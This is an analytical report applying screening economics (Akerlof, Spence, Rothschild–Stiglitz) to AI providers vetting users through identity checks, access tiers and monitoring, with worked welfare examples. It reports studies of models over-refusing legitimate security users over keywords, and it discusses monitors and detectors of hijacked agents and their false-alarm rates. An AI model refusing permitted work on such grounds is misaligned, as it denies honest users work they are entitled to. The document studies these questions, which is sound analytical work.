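# Screening AI users whose intent cannot be observed: identity checks, access tiers, monitoring and their welfare cost

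## Why an AI provider cannot tell honest users from malicious ones

Companies that sell access to capable AI models cannot see what their customers intend to do with them. Most customers want help with legitimate work, but some want help with fraud, computer break-ins or worse. In economics, screening is any rule that the less informed side of a deal uses to sort the better informed side. An AI provider can screen users by checking who they are, by reserving certain capabilities for certain professions, or by monitoring what they do with the model once they have access. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly in used car sales, hiring and insurance. Their results explain a good deal about access to AI, though an AI model differs from an insurance policy in who bears the losses from a bad customer and in how much it costs to serve a good one.

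A security tester might ask an AI model to confirm, with a short working program, that a flaw in their company's web server can be exploited, because the engineers want proof before they interrupt the service for a repair. A thief might send the same request, word for word, and use the program to break in. The correct answer is the same in both cases. Such a request is called dual-use because its answer serves both legitimate work and attack. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of someone asking for the most effective ways to hack a network, and point out that whether an answer is harmless depends largely on context that the developer often lacks.

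The sender can add context, such as a statement that the company has authorised the test, but a thief can write that as easily as a tester can.

Models that can see only the text of a request tend to judge it by its vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in computer defence, where every user was legitimate. The models refused 291 times, or 12.2%, ranging from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for a safety-focused one. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words like "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them, and explicit authorisation did not remove the effect. Refusing a request over a word is plainly a mistake when the same request in other words would be accepted. Discounting the authorisation is easier to defend, because the models could not check it. Since the sample contains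 no attackers, the 12.2% is a false rejection rate (the share of honest users whom a screen refuses) and can't be used to estimate how many attackers the same caution would have stopped.

One response is to judge the content of a request instead of the user's stated intent. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring the technical substance of a request on five dimensions: its contribution to an offensive action, the offensive risk, the technical complexity, the defensive benefit, and how often legitimate users are expected to make it. That should be more consistent than reacting to keywords. But a policy based only on content must give a security tester and a thief the same answer when they send the same request. It can at best be right on average, and that average depends on the malicious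 share, the fraction of the people asking who intend misuse.

### Private information and adverse selection

Economists call a user's intent type (honest or malicious) private information because the user knows it and the provider does not. Private information leads to adverse selection, in which an offer open to everyone also attracts customers the seller would refuse if it could see their type. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences distinguishes the two terms as cause and consequence in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), its account of that year's economics prize.

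Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can stop trade entirely. In his model of the used-car market, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot see quality. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less offer them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 3/2 × p/2, or three quarters of the price. This holds at every price, so nobody trades. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the legitimate business that dishonest sellers drive out.

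Akerlof's medical insurance example is closer to the AI case than his car market example, because the seller lacks information in insurance, whereas the buyer does in the car market. Insurers have trouble judging the health of applicants over 65. If they raise the premium to cover their costs, the healthiest applicants drop out. The remaining applicants are sicker on average, so the premium has to rise again, possibly until no policy sells. An AI provider could start a similar process if it responded to misuse by imposing a burden on every user, such as a long application form. Casual honest users would give up first, while determined attackers would fill in the form.

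### Screening, signalling and incentive constraints

Private information can be revealed in two ways, signalling and screening, which Stiglitz and Weiss (1990) distinguish by who moves first in *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*. In signalling, the informed side moves first, as when a tester presents a professional certificate before anyone asks for it. In screening, the uninformed side moves first, as when a provider publishes its entry requirements and waits to see who meets them.

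A provider can separate honest users from malicious ones only if something costs the two types different amounts. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this with two groups of workers, one producing 1 unit of value and the other 2. An employer who cannot tell them apart pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everybody else. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 1/2, and Spence assumes for simplicity that it teaches them nothing useful. The less productive forgo education if 1 > 2 − y\*, so y\* must be above 1. The more productive get it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, so y\* must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. If education cost both groups 1 per unit, no threshold would work, because y\* would have to be both above and below 1.

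The two inequalities are incentive constraints, which require each type to prefer the option meant for it to the option meant for the other type. For an AI provider, the corresponding quantity is the mimicry cost, which is what a malicious user must spend to look honest to the screen. It must exceed what access is worth to the attacker, while an honest user's cost of passing must stay below what access is worth to that user. In Spence's example, raising y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't improve sorting or affect the less productive group, but it raises costs for the more productive group. Similarly, once a screen keeps malicious users out, making it stricter only burdens honest users.

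Spence uses "signal" only for attributes that a person can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education, and uses "index" for those a person cannot change, such as age. An index therefore helps distinguish types of applicant only if those types already differ in it.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, asked what the uninformed side can do. Their insurers know that some customers have more accidents than others, but not which ones. In their model, a single policy for everyone cannot last, because a rival can attract the careful customers with a policy that has a lower premium and less cover. A pair of policies can last, one offering full cover at a high premium and the other partial cover at a low premium. Customers then sort themselves, because accident-prone customers value full cover enough to pay the high premium and careful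 ones do not. Here too, the careful customers are the ones who lose from the sorting. They get less cover than they would have bought if insurers could recognise them, and the accident-prone customers are no better off as a result.

A menu of options can separate two types of user when they want different things. The tester and the thief both want the working program, so if the provider offered a weaker and a stronger model, both would choose the stronger. To separate them, the provider has to attach a condition to the stronger model that the thief minds more than the tester does. If users must leave a verified name on file, for example, the tester gives up a little privacy, while the thief loses the anonymity that the crime may depend on.

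The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) page recounts Leonid Hurwicz's definition of a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. An access policy is a mechanism whose messages are forms, documents and prompts, and whose outcomes are admission and refusal. By the revelation principle, anyone looking for the best mechanism need only consider those that ask people for their private information directly and make it in their interest to answer truthfully. Asking users whether they mean harm fails that condition, since a thief gains by denying it. So if the tester and the thief want the same outcome, and every message is equally easy for both to send, no questionnaire will admit one and refuse the other.

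### Who pays for a bad customer

Insurance is the closest textbook case, but it differs from the AI case because the insurer itself loses money on bad risks and so has a strong reason to look for them. Rothschild and Stiglitz write the insurer's expected profit on a policy as (1 − p) times the premium, minus p times the net payout, where p is the customer's chance of an accident. With a premium of 100 and a net payout of 900, the insurer expects to make 50 on a customer with a 5% chance of an accident and to lose 100 on one with a 20% chance.

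A malicious AI user pays the same subscription as anyone else and may well be profitable. Most of the harm falls on third parties, such as a firm whose server the user breaks into and the people whose records were on it. The market therefore need not collapse like Akerlof's used-car market, where too few useful sales took place. The provider can keep selling to honest and malicious users alike, and the market fails because too many harmful transactions take place. Raising the price does not solve this problem as it does in insurance, where a high enough premium makes even an accident-prone customer worth covering. A higher fee from a malicious user goes to the provider and does nothing for the victims.

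The provider may also never learn which users were malicious. In Spence's model, employers eventually see how productive each recruit is and correct any mistaken beliefs about what education indicates. A provider that admits a thief may never hear of the break-in, or may be unable to link it to an account, so a poor screen can go unnoticed for a long time.

Lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation make the provider bear some of the harm, and the law can make it bear more. Anderljung and Hazell cite the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, giving banks a reason to invest in security against fraud by other people.

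### What a refusal wastes, and why a provider can refuse at all

The provider's other error, turning away an honest user, causes a large loss because one person's use of an AI model doesn't preclude another's. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) calls such a good nonrival. A seat on an aeroplane, by contrast, is rival. If an airline wrongly turns a passenger away from a full flight, the next person in the queue gets the seat, and the loss is only the difference between what the seat was worth to each of them. When an AI provider refuses an honest user, nobody takes that user's place, so the full value of their access is lost.

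Suppose a session with the model is worth $500 to the tester, costs the provider $5 in computing and sells for $20. A refusal destroys $495 of value, of which the provider loses only its $15 margin and the tester loses $480. A provider that considers only its own profit therefore gives too little weight to both the loss from refusing honest users and the harm from admitting malicious ones, and we can't tell from theory alone which error it will make more often.

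*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) applies Romer's two properties to language models, saying that they can serve millions of people at near-zero marginal cost and that access to them can still be restricted. "Near-zero" understates the cost of a job that keeps a model working for hours, and the paper's theory includes a congestion point beyond which additional users degrade the service for others. Below that point, the arithmetic above holds as long as the fee covers the cost of computing. The paper's model of competing developers also implies that firms restrict access for commercial reasons more than a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would.

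A developer can exclude users when it runs the model on its own computers. Customers send text and get text back, but never hold the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Because every request goes through the developer, it can ask for a name, apply a filter or close an account. Anderljung and Hazell note that little of this control remains once users have the model itself. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The instruments that follow therefore cannot be applied to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

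This report covers three screening tools. An identity check, which banks call know-your-customer or KYC, verifies who a customer is. An access tier is a level of permitted use with its own entry requirements and conditions, so a verified security tester may get answers that an anonymous user does not. In usage monitoring, software or people review requests and account behaviour after a user is admitted.

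### How the idea of vetting users developed

Other dangerous technologies had access controls long before AI did. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) named chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology as fields whose successes and failures AI policy might learn from. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell proposed specific measures for AI. Developers could run know-your-customer checks, compare users with lists of known scammers or the US government's Entity List of restricted parties, and withdraw access from people who seemed to be misusing a model. For models that can predict toxins, they suggested filtering the most dangerous outputs, with an approval process for researchers working on countermeasures. They also suggested judging users by their behaviour across many outputs, since a pattern reveals more than a single request.

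Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They considered restrictions on capabilities less targeted than punishing or repairing harm afterwards. They thought restrictions were justified where those later remedies were too weak, where the potential harm was large, or where a measure could reduce misuse with little effect on other uses.

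*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) describes how Google DeepMind can restrict models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses. The company would also monitor use, and a user who often sets off the monitors can lose access. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (May 2025) proposes finer divisions. A provider would refuse borderline requests by default, sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and require a form of verification for each. In pathogen biology, for example, an identity check might give a user access to protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, while questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. This would solve the dilemma only if the certificate were much harder for a malicious applicant to get than for a biologist, which is Spence's condition.

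## What an imperfect screen costs: the welfare arithmetic

No screen separates honest users from malicious ones perfectly. Some attackers will obtain a biosafety certificate, and some honest biologists don't have one. A provider must therefore decide how many honest users it will refuse to stop one attacker. The answer depends on the honest value, v, the social gain from admitting one honest user, and on the misuse harm, h, the expected social loss from admitting one malicious user. Both amounts include effects on people other than the provider, so v includes everything a security tester gains from a session, and h includes the losses of a thief's victims.

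### The admission threshold

Suppose a provider weighs everything it knows about an applicant and puts the probability of malice at q. Admitting the applicant gains v with probability 1 − q and loses h with probability q, so the expected gain is (1 − q)v − qh. Refusing gains and loses nothing. Admission is therefore better when (1 − q)v is greater than qh, which rearranges to

q < v/(v + h).

If v is $500 and h is $200,000, the threshold is 500/200,500, or about 0.25%. The provider should then refuse an applicant who is 99% likely to be honest, because a 1% chance of losing $200,000 outweighs a 99% chance of gaining $500.

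Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) shows that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds L/(L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy person and P is the gain from treating a sick one. Refusing a user is like treating a patient, with v in place of L and h in place of P. Rousson and Zumbrunn add that the ratio of L to P is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. People will disagree at least as much about v and h.

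Before the provider has any evidence about an applicant, q equals the malicious share, π. Evidence multiplies the odds of malice by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that evidence is among malicious applicants as among honest ones. Under the threshold, the provider should refuse an applicant when this ratio exceeds (1 − π)v/(πh). With π at 0.1% and the values above, that is 499.5/200, or about 2.5. Suppose 1% of honest applicants and 4% of malicious ones sign up with a disposable email address. The ratio is 4, so a provider that knew nothing else should refuse anyone who used one. If 2% of malicious applicants used them, the ratio would be 2 and the provider should admit these applicants.

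### Welfare per applicant

The same reasoning gives the value of a whole screen. A share 1 − π of applicants are honest, and the screen admits all of them except the false rejection rate, α. A share π are malicious, and the screen admits all of them except the detection rate, δ. The provider and the applicant together also spend the screening cost, c, on every application. Average welfare per applicant is therefore

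(1 − π)(1 − α)v − π(1 − δ)h − c.

Open access refuses nobody and spends nothing on screening, so it yields (1 − π)v − πh. Closing the model to everyone yields zero. A provider with perfect and free knowledge of each applicant's intent would admit exactly the honest ones and get (1 − π)v. Subtracting the screen's welfare from that ideal leaves three costs:

- honest users refused, (1 − π)αv
- harm from attackers whom the screen lets in, π(1 − δ)h
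- the cost of screening itself, c.

A screen is better than open access when the harm it prevents, πδh, exceeds the value it destroys, (1 − π)αv, plus the cost of screening. Anderljung and Hazell propose an earlier version of this comparison for AI. They multiply a Value Ratio, the total harm of misuse divided by the total value of use, by a Targetedness Ratio, which compares an intervention's effect on misuse with its effect on use. If a refusal removes all of a user's value or harm, the product of the two ratios is πδh/((1 − π)αv). A product above 1 means that the intervention prevents more harm than the value it destroys, before counting the cost of running it.

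The formula assumes that the pool of applicants is fixed, that attackers don't adapt to the screen, and that honest users whom the provider refuses get no benefit from alternatives. It also gives no weight to what a malicious user gains from a crime.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider receives 100,000 applications for access to a model that is good at finding security flaws. One applicant in 1,000 is malicious, so 100 are malicious and 99,900 are honest. An honest user is worth $500, and a malicious one does $200,000 of harm. The screen detects 90% of malicious applicants, refuses 5% of honest ones and costs $5 per application.

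Under open access, the honest users create $49.95 million of value and the malicious ones do $20 million of harm, so welfare is $29.95 million. The screen admits 94,905 honest users, who create $47.45 million, and 10 malicious ones, who do $2 million of harm. After $0.5 million of screening costs, welfare is $44.95 million, or $15 million more than under open access.

Perfect knowledge of users' intent would yield $49.95 million, so the screen falls $5.0 million short. Half of that, $2.5 million, is the value that the 4,995 honest users the screen refused would have created. Another $2.0 million is harm done by the 10 attackers who got in, and the remaining $0.5 million is the cost of screening.

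Even a poor screen would be worthwhile here. Its false rejections and running costs come to about $3.0 million, and it prevents δ × $20 million in harm, so it beats open access if it detects more than about 15% of malicious applicants. At 90% detection, screening could cost up to $155 per applicant before open access became the better policy. A check that takes an applicant an hour could fit within that limit, but one that delays urgent work by several weeks might not.

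Counting mistakes would give the opposite ranking, because open access misjudges 100 applicants and the screen misjudges 5,005. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use the same ratio of 999 to 1 to explain why accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. A rule that puts everybody in the larger class is right 99.9% of the time. Open access is that rule in this example, and it costs $15 million more than a screen that is right only 95% of the time.

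### When harm is ten times greater

Now suppose each malicious user does $2 million of harm and nothing else changes. Under open access, the 100 malicious users would do $200 million of harm, four times the value of all the honest use, so a provider with no screen should close the model.

| Policy | Welfare if h = $200,000 | Welfare if h = $2 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect knowledge | $49.95m | $49.95m |
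| Screen | $44.95m | $26.95m |
| Open access | $29.95m | −$150.05m |
| Closed to everyone | $0 | $0 |

The screen still yields about $27 million. But it now has to be better than closure instead of open access, which requires detecting more than about 76.5% of malicious applicants. Below that rate, admitted attackers do more harm than admitted honest users do good.

The change occurs because the admission threshold falls to 0.025%, or about one in 4,000, when the harm is $2 million. An unscreened applicant's chance of being malicious is one in 1,000, which is above that threshold, but the chance for an applicant who passes the screen is 10 in 94,915, or about one in 9,500, which is below it.

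When harm is $200,000, the screen takes access away from 4,995 honest users, but when harm is $2 million, it gives access to 94,905 honest users who would otherwise have had none. People who object that a screen excludes honest users are comparing it with open access, which is fair only if open access would be acceptable. If a model is dangerous enough, honest users stand to gain the most from a better screen.

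Refusing honest users still costs $2.5 million, but the 10 remaining attackers now account for $20 million of the $23 million shortfall. One more percentage point of detection is now worth $2 million, up from $0.2 million, while one more point of false rejection costs $0.5 million in both cases.

### How strict the screen should be

So far the error rates have been fixed, but a provider can usually choose them. A typical screen gives each applicant a suspicion score and refuses those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more malicious applicants but also refuses more honest ones. Plotting δ against α for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which starts where the screen refuses nobody and ends where it refuses everybody. A screen that refused people at random would follow the diagonal, since it would refuse both types at the same rate. A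 useful screen's curve lies above the diagonal. It rises steeply at first, because the most suspicious applicants include a large share of the malicious ones, and then flattens as the provider refuses people who look more ordinary.

A small increase in α costs (1 − π)v for each unit of extra false rejection. The extra detection it brings is worth πh per unit. The provider should therefore make the screen stricter until the extra detection from one more unit of false rejection has fallen to

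(1 − π)v/(πh).

This is the likelihood ratio from the rule for single applicants. The two agree because the slope of the curve at any cut-off is the likelihood ratio of applicants exactly at that cut-off. Provost and Fawcett use the same expression for the slope of straight lines on the graph that join screens of equal expected cost. If honest cases outnumber malicious ones by 5 to 1 and both errors cost the same, the lines have a slope of 5, which favours lenient screens. If a miss instead costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope drops to 1/5.

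In the worked example the required slope is 2.5 when harm is $200,000 and 0.25 when it is $2 million. Suppose the provider could run the same screen at any of these six settings, also invented:

| False rejection rate (α) | Detection rate (δ) | Points of detection gained per extra point of α | Welfare if h = $200,000 | Welfare if h = $2 million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 83% | – | $45.80m | $15.20m |
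| 1% | 85% | 4 | $45.95m | $18.95m |
| 2% | 87% | 2 | $45.85m | $22.45m |
| 5% | 90% | 1 | $44.95m | $26.95m |
| 10% | 92% | 0.4 | $42.86m | $28.46m |
| 20% | 94% | 0.2 | $38.26m | $27.46m |

With harm at $200,000, raising the false rejection rate is worthwhile only if each added percentage point raises detection by more than 2.5 points. Going from 0.5% to 1% raises detection by 4 points per added point, but going from 1% to 2% raises it by only 2. With harm at $2 million, the provider should raise the false rejection rate to 10%. The 5% rate in the original example was too strict for the smaller harm and too lenient for the larger one.

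The table also shows that whether to screen and how strictly to screen are separate questions. At $200,000 of harm, the strictest setting still beats open access by more than $8 million, and Anderljung and Hazell's product is still about 1.9, but that setting yields nearly $8 million less than the best one. The product is an average over the whole screen, so a favourable value can't justify the last increase in strictness.

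In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the strictness of a real monitor by weighting its errors. Their probes are small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini model and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic and 5 to the rate of missed attacks, so a one-point rise in false alarms was acceptable only if it raised detection by at least 10 points. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, these weights would be right when a missed attack does about 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.

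An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of only 1, and Kramár and colleagues raised it to 5 because that version missed so many. For one probe design, the change cut the share of short attack prompts missed from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%, a gain of about 17 points of detection per point of false alarms. But false alarms on harmless security questions rose from 2.0% to 6.7%, so the gain there was only 1.7 points per point of false alarms. Kramár and colleagues gave these errors a low weight, 2, because they considered occasional false alarms on such questions acceptable. In effect, they looked at the error rates and chose weights that improved them, which is understandable when nobody has good estimates of π and h.

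### Why most refused users are honest

In the worked example, the screen refuses 5,085 people, of whom 4,995 (98%) are honest. The share is this high, even though the screen refuses 90% of malicious applicants and only 5% of honest ones, because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1.

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is the malicious share. Axelsson worked out its consequences for software that detects break-ins on a computer network in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in 10 records, so only 2 records in 100,000 relate to an intrusion. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.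 With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and the person watching them would soon stop paying attention. Several systems that other researchers had tested produced false alarms at 10 to 1,000 times the rate Axelsson thought tolerable.

Better detection barely reduces the share of refused applicants who are honest. If the screen in the worked example caught every malicious applicant, 98% of those it refused would still be honest. Cutting the false rejection rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would lower that share to 85%.

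The problem persists in current AI monitoring. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that check an AI agent's record of actions for signs that an attacker has taken control. They audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. In their own tests, one detector scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be true, and if 0.1% were, their formula puts the figure at 0.4%. Changing only how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks moved the 7.6% to anywhere between 3.9% and 11.7%.

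A screen with this many false alarms can still be worth using. Before running costs, refusing users raises welfare if the malicious share among them exceeds v/(v + h), which is 0.25% when harm is $200,000. This screen's share is 1.8%, and refusing those 5,085 people destroys $2.5 million of value but prevents $18 million of harm. A screen whose alerts were correct only 0.4% of the time would also be worth using if it cost little to run.

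The base rate matters much more when the provider decides what to do after a refusal. A provider that reported refused applicants to the police, or shared their names with other providers, would be accusing 55 honest people for every malicious one. That would raise the cost of a false rejection far above the $500 of lost use, so the provider should require a higher likelihood ratio before refusing an applicant.

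Reviewing refused applicants a second time is also not always worthwhile. Suppose a review costs $100 per person and restores access to 80% of the refused honest users. It recovers $2.0 million of value at a cost of $0.5 million. But if reviewers also wrongly clear 10% of the 90 attackers the first screen caught, those nine people do $1.8 million of harm, and the review makes things worse overall. The review is worthwhile only if reviewers wrongly clear fewer than about 8% of those attackers.

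### When nobody knows the malicious share or the harm

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody has the numbers it needs. Researchers who need a malicious share generally assume one. Axelsson's 0.002% was a guess about a hypothetical site, and Axelsson called such probabilities subjective. Abbasi and colleagues tried attack rates from 1% to 10%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict harmful behaviour by language models, uses 8%, a rate for malicious user queries, as the closest available proxy. These rates refer to different things (log records, agent sessions and queries), but a provider looking for a figure to borrow would find that the highest is several thousand times the lowest.

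Enforcement figures don't establish how many users are malicious either. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It had banned 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Malicious use is unlikely to have grown eightfold in six months, and Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking other rules, such as using the service from an unsupported country. At the other extreme, Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which covered only the cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

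Even a complete count of refusals would be of little help in estimating π. In the worked example, the screen refuses 5,085 people. If the number of malicious applicants fell from 100 to 50, the screen would still refuse about 5,042. Nearly all refusals are errors, so the count mostly reflects the false rejection rate.

When malice is rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so π and h affect the choice between policies almost entirely through their product, πh, which is the expected harm per unscreened applicant. It is $200 in the original example and $2,000 in the variant. A provider that can estimate πh doesn't need to know whether the harm comes from many petty fraudsters or a few serious attackers.

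With the error rates and costs of the worked example, the screen is the best of the three policies when the expected harm per applicant is between about $33 and $4,700. Below $33 the provider should open the model to everyone, and above $4,700 it should close it. So if the provider estimates the harm at around $400, the true figure could be ten times higher or lower and the screen would still be best. If the screen detected only 50% of malicious applicants, the range would shrink to between $60 and $940, leaving much less room for error in the estimate.

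Rousson and Zumbrunn recommend testing medical predictions this way, by comparing treatment according to the model with treating everyone and treating no one, over the whole range of thresholds people might hold. Their example uses 4,658 people from a long-running heart study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. Their more complex model was better than both simple strategies for thresholds between roughly 15% and 50%. When they fixed the model's cut-off at the point that looked best on a standard measure of accuracy, the model soon became worse than treating everyone or no one as the threshold moved away from that point. A provider that tunes a screen for accuracy and ignores v and h could make the same mistake.

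Some conclusions hold without any estimate of harm. In the worked example, most refused users are honest whenever π is below 5.3%. At the 8% in *PreAct-Bench*, 61% of refused users would be malicious. A provider can also rule out any screen that refuses more honest users than another, detects fewer malicious ones and costs no less. Provost and Fawcett extend this to many screens by drawing the tightest convex boundary around their points on the graph. Only screens on the upper-left part of that boundary can be best for some combination of base rate and costs.

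The best level of strictness is much less robust. In the table of settings, a tenfold change in harm moved the best false rejection rate from 1% to 10%. The size of the gain and the split of the shortfall also depend on πh. Whether the screen restricts access or makes it possible depends on whether the expected harm is above or below v, here about $500 per applicant.

A provider that is unsure of πh should use its probability-weighted average, because welfare is linear in it. Suppose the expected harm per applicant has a 90% chance of being $20 and a 10% chance of being $20,000. Open access would be best at $20, but the average is $2,018, where the screen is best and open access is worse than closure. Small probabilities of severe harm can therefore determine which policy is best, so a provider should estimate them with particular care.

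*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) applies a similar test to the broader question of whether developers should release model weights. It calculates the welfare of four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. No policy was best in more than half of them. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, giving defenders access before everyone else in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities, since they depend on the ranges the paper's model samples. Controlled access did best when misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find substitutes.

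### When a few users do most of the harm

The formula uses an average harm, but malicious users differ enormously in how much harm they do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and financially motivated criminals, in cases ranging from fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents. Anthropic selected these as its most notable cases, so they can't show how harm is distributed among ordinary offenders, but they make it unlikely that all malicious users do about the same amount.

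Suppose that 99 of the 100 malicious applicants in the worked example are fraudsters who would each do $10,000 of harm, and the other, a dangerous user, would do $19.01 million. Total harm is still $20 million, an average of $200,000 per malicious applicant. A screen that catches 90 of the fraudsters but misses the dangerous user detects 90% of malicious applicants but prevents only 4.5% of the harm. Welfare is then $27.85 million, less than under open access. A screen that caught only the dangerous user would detect 1% of malicious applicants and yield welfare of $45.96 million.

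The arithmetic still works if δ means the share of harm the screen prevents instead of the share of malicious users it refuses, with the break-even points of 15% and 76.5% now applying to harm. This makes published detection rates less reassuring, because the most dangerous users are likely to have the most money and skill to appear honest.

The value that honest users create can be just as uneven. An engineer who maintains software that millions of people use may create more value with a security model than thousands of casual users. If the 5% of honest applicants whom the screen refuses accounted for 20% of the value from all honest applicants, false rejections would cost $10 million instead of $2.5 million. There is some reason to expect this in computer security, because the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested raised far more false alarms on harmless security questions than on ordinary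 traffic.

Concentrated harm also makes it hard to learn from experience. Suppose the screen has a 90% chance of stopping the dangerous user and catches 90% of the fraudsters. If one such pool of applicants arrives each year, welfare is about $46.9 million in nine years out of ten and $27.8 million in the other. If the screen had only a 50% chance of stopping that user, the provider would still have an even chance of a good first year, and could easily take it as proof that the screen worked.

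## Identity checks and other attributes that stand in for intent

AI providers cannot observe what users intend, but they can check who users are. Anthropic began checking the identities of Claude users in April 2026, in a "small number of cases" according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Knowing a user's identity helps a provider only if honest and malicious users differ in who they are or in how willing they are to identify themselves. The same is true of nationality, profession and employer, which governments and researchers have used or proposed as substitutes for intent.

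### How an identity check works

The check starts with a prompt in the user's account. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* says the prompt may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. It doesn't name the capabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes the people asked as flagged users, which would mean Anthropic mostly checks accounts it already has some reason to suspect.

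Checking only flagged accounts is much cheaper than checking everyone. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 applicants are malicious. If an automatic filter flagged 1% of the honest applicants and 20% of the malicious ones, the provider would check 1,019 people, about 2% of whom would be malicious, compared with 0.1% of all applicants. But it would never check the other 80 malicious applicants.

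The user first photographs a physical, government-issued photo ID. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. It rejects scans, digital licences, temporary paper documents, student cards and employee badges. The user may then have to take a live selfie. Software compares the face with the photo on the document and runs a liveness test to check that the camera is seeing a real person and not a picture. Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* describes the selfie as a way to confirm that the person presenting the document also holds the account.

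An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic is the data controller, so it decides how Persona may use the data and how long to keep it. Anthropic's staff can open a record on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems.

Users who fail the check can try again several times. According to Anthropic, better lighting or a different document fixes most failures, and anyone who runs out of attempts can ask for help through a form. In the version of its page published in April, Anthropic said the check usually takes under five minutes and listed reasons it might ban someone afterwards, including repeated breaches of its usage policy, an account opened in an unsupported country, and being under 18. Banned users can appeal to the company's Safeguards team. The later version extends the procedure to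 organisations, which must supply a legal name, address and registration number, and an identity document for the person acting on their behalf.

Anthropic then added the checks to its privacy policy, in a change published on 8 June 2026 and effective from 8 July. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change applies only to consumer accounts (Claude Free, Pro and Max), not to businesses on Team or Enterprise plans or developers who connect their own software to the models.

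### What a name reveals and what it leaves out

A successful identity check links an account to a person, to any records about that person, and usually to a country. The provider can then compare the name with sanctions lists, see whether it has banned the same person before, and work out which country's police and courts could act. But the provider does not learn why the person wants access. The security tester and the thief from the first section both have passports, and a thief with no criminal record will pass with a genuine one.

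The check can still keep out attackers who would rather leave than give their names. The risk of giving a real name depends on where the attacker lives, and it is very small in a country whose police ignore foreign requests.

The provider can't calculate the detection rate from its own figures. It can count the people who abandon the check, but they include both attackers who fear exposure and honest users who dislike sending a passport to a company they have never heard of. The detection rate also omits any harm the check prevents among malicious users who pass it, some of whom may behave because they know the provider could trace a crime to them.

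### Tagging

Economists have a theory of rules that treat people according to a visible attribute. In *The economics of "tagging" as applied to the optimal income tax*, Akerlof (1978) considered a government that wants to help the poor. If it guarantees everybody an income of 40% of the national average, it must collect 40% of all income in tax, before any other spending. If the poor are 10% of the population and the government can recognise them, it can pay only them, and a 4% tax is enough. Attributes such as old age or blindness can serve as tags because they are easier to observe than a person's ability to earn and harder to fake.

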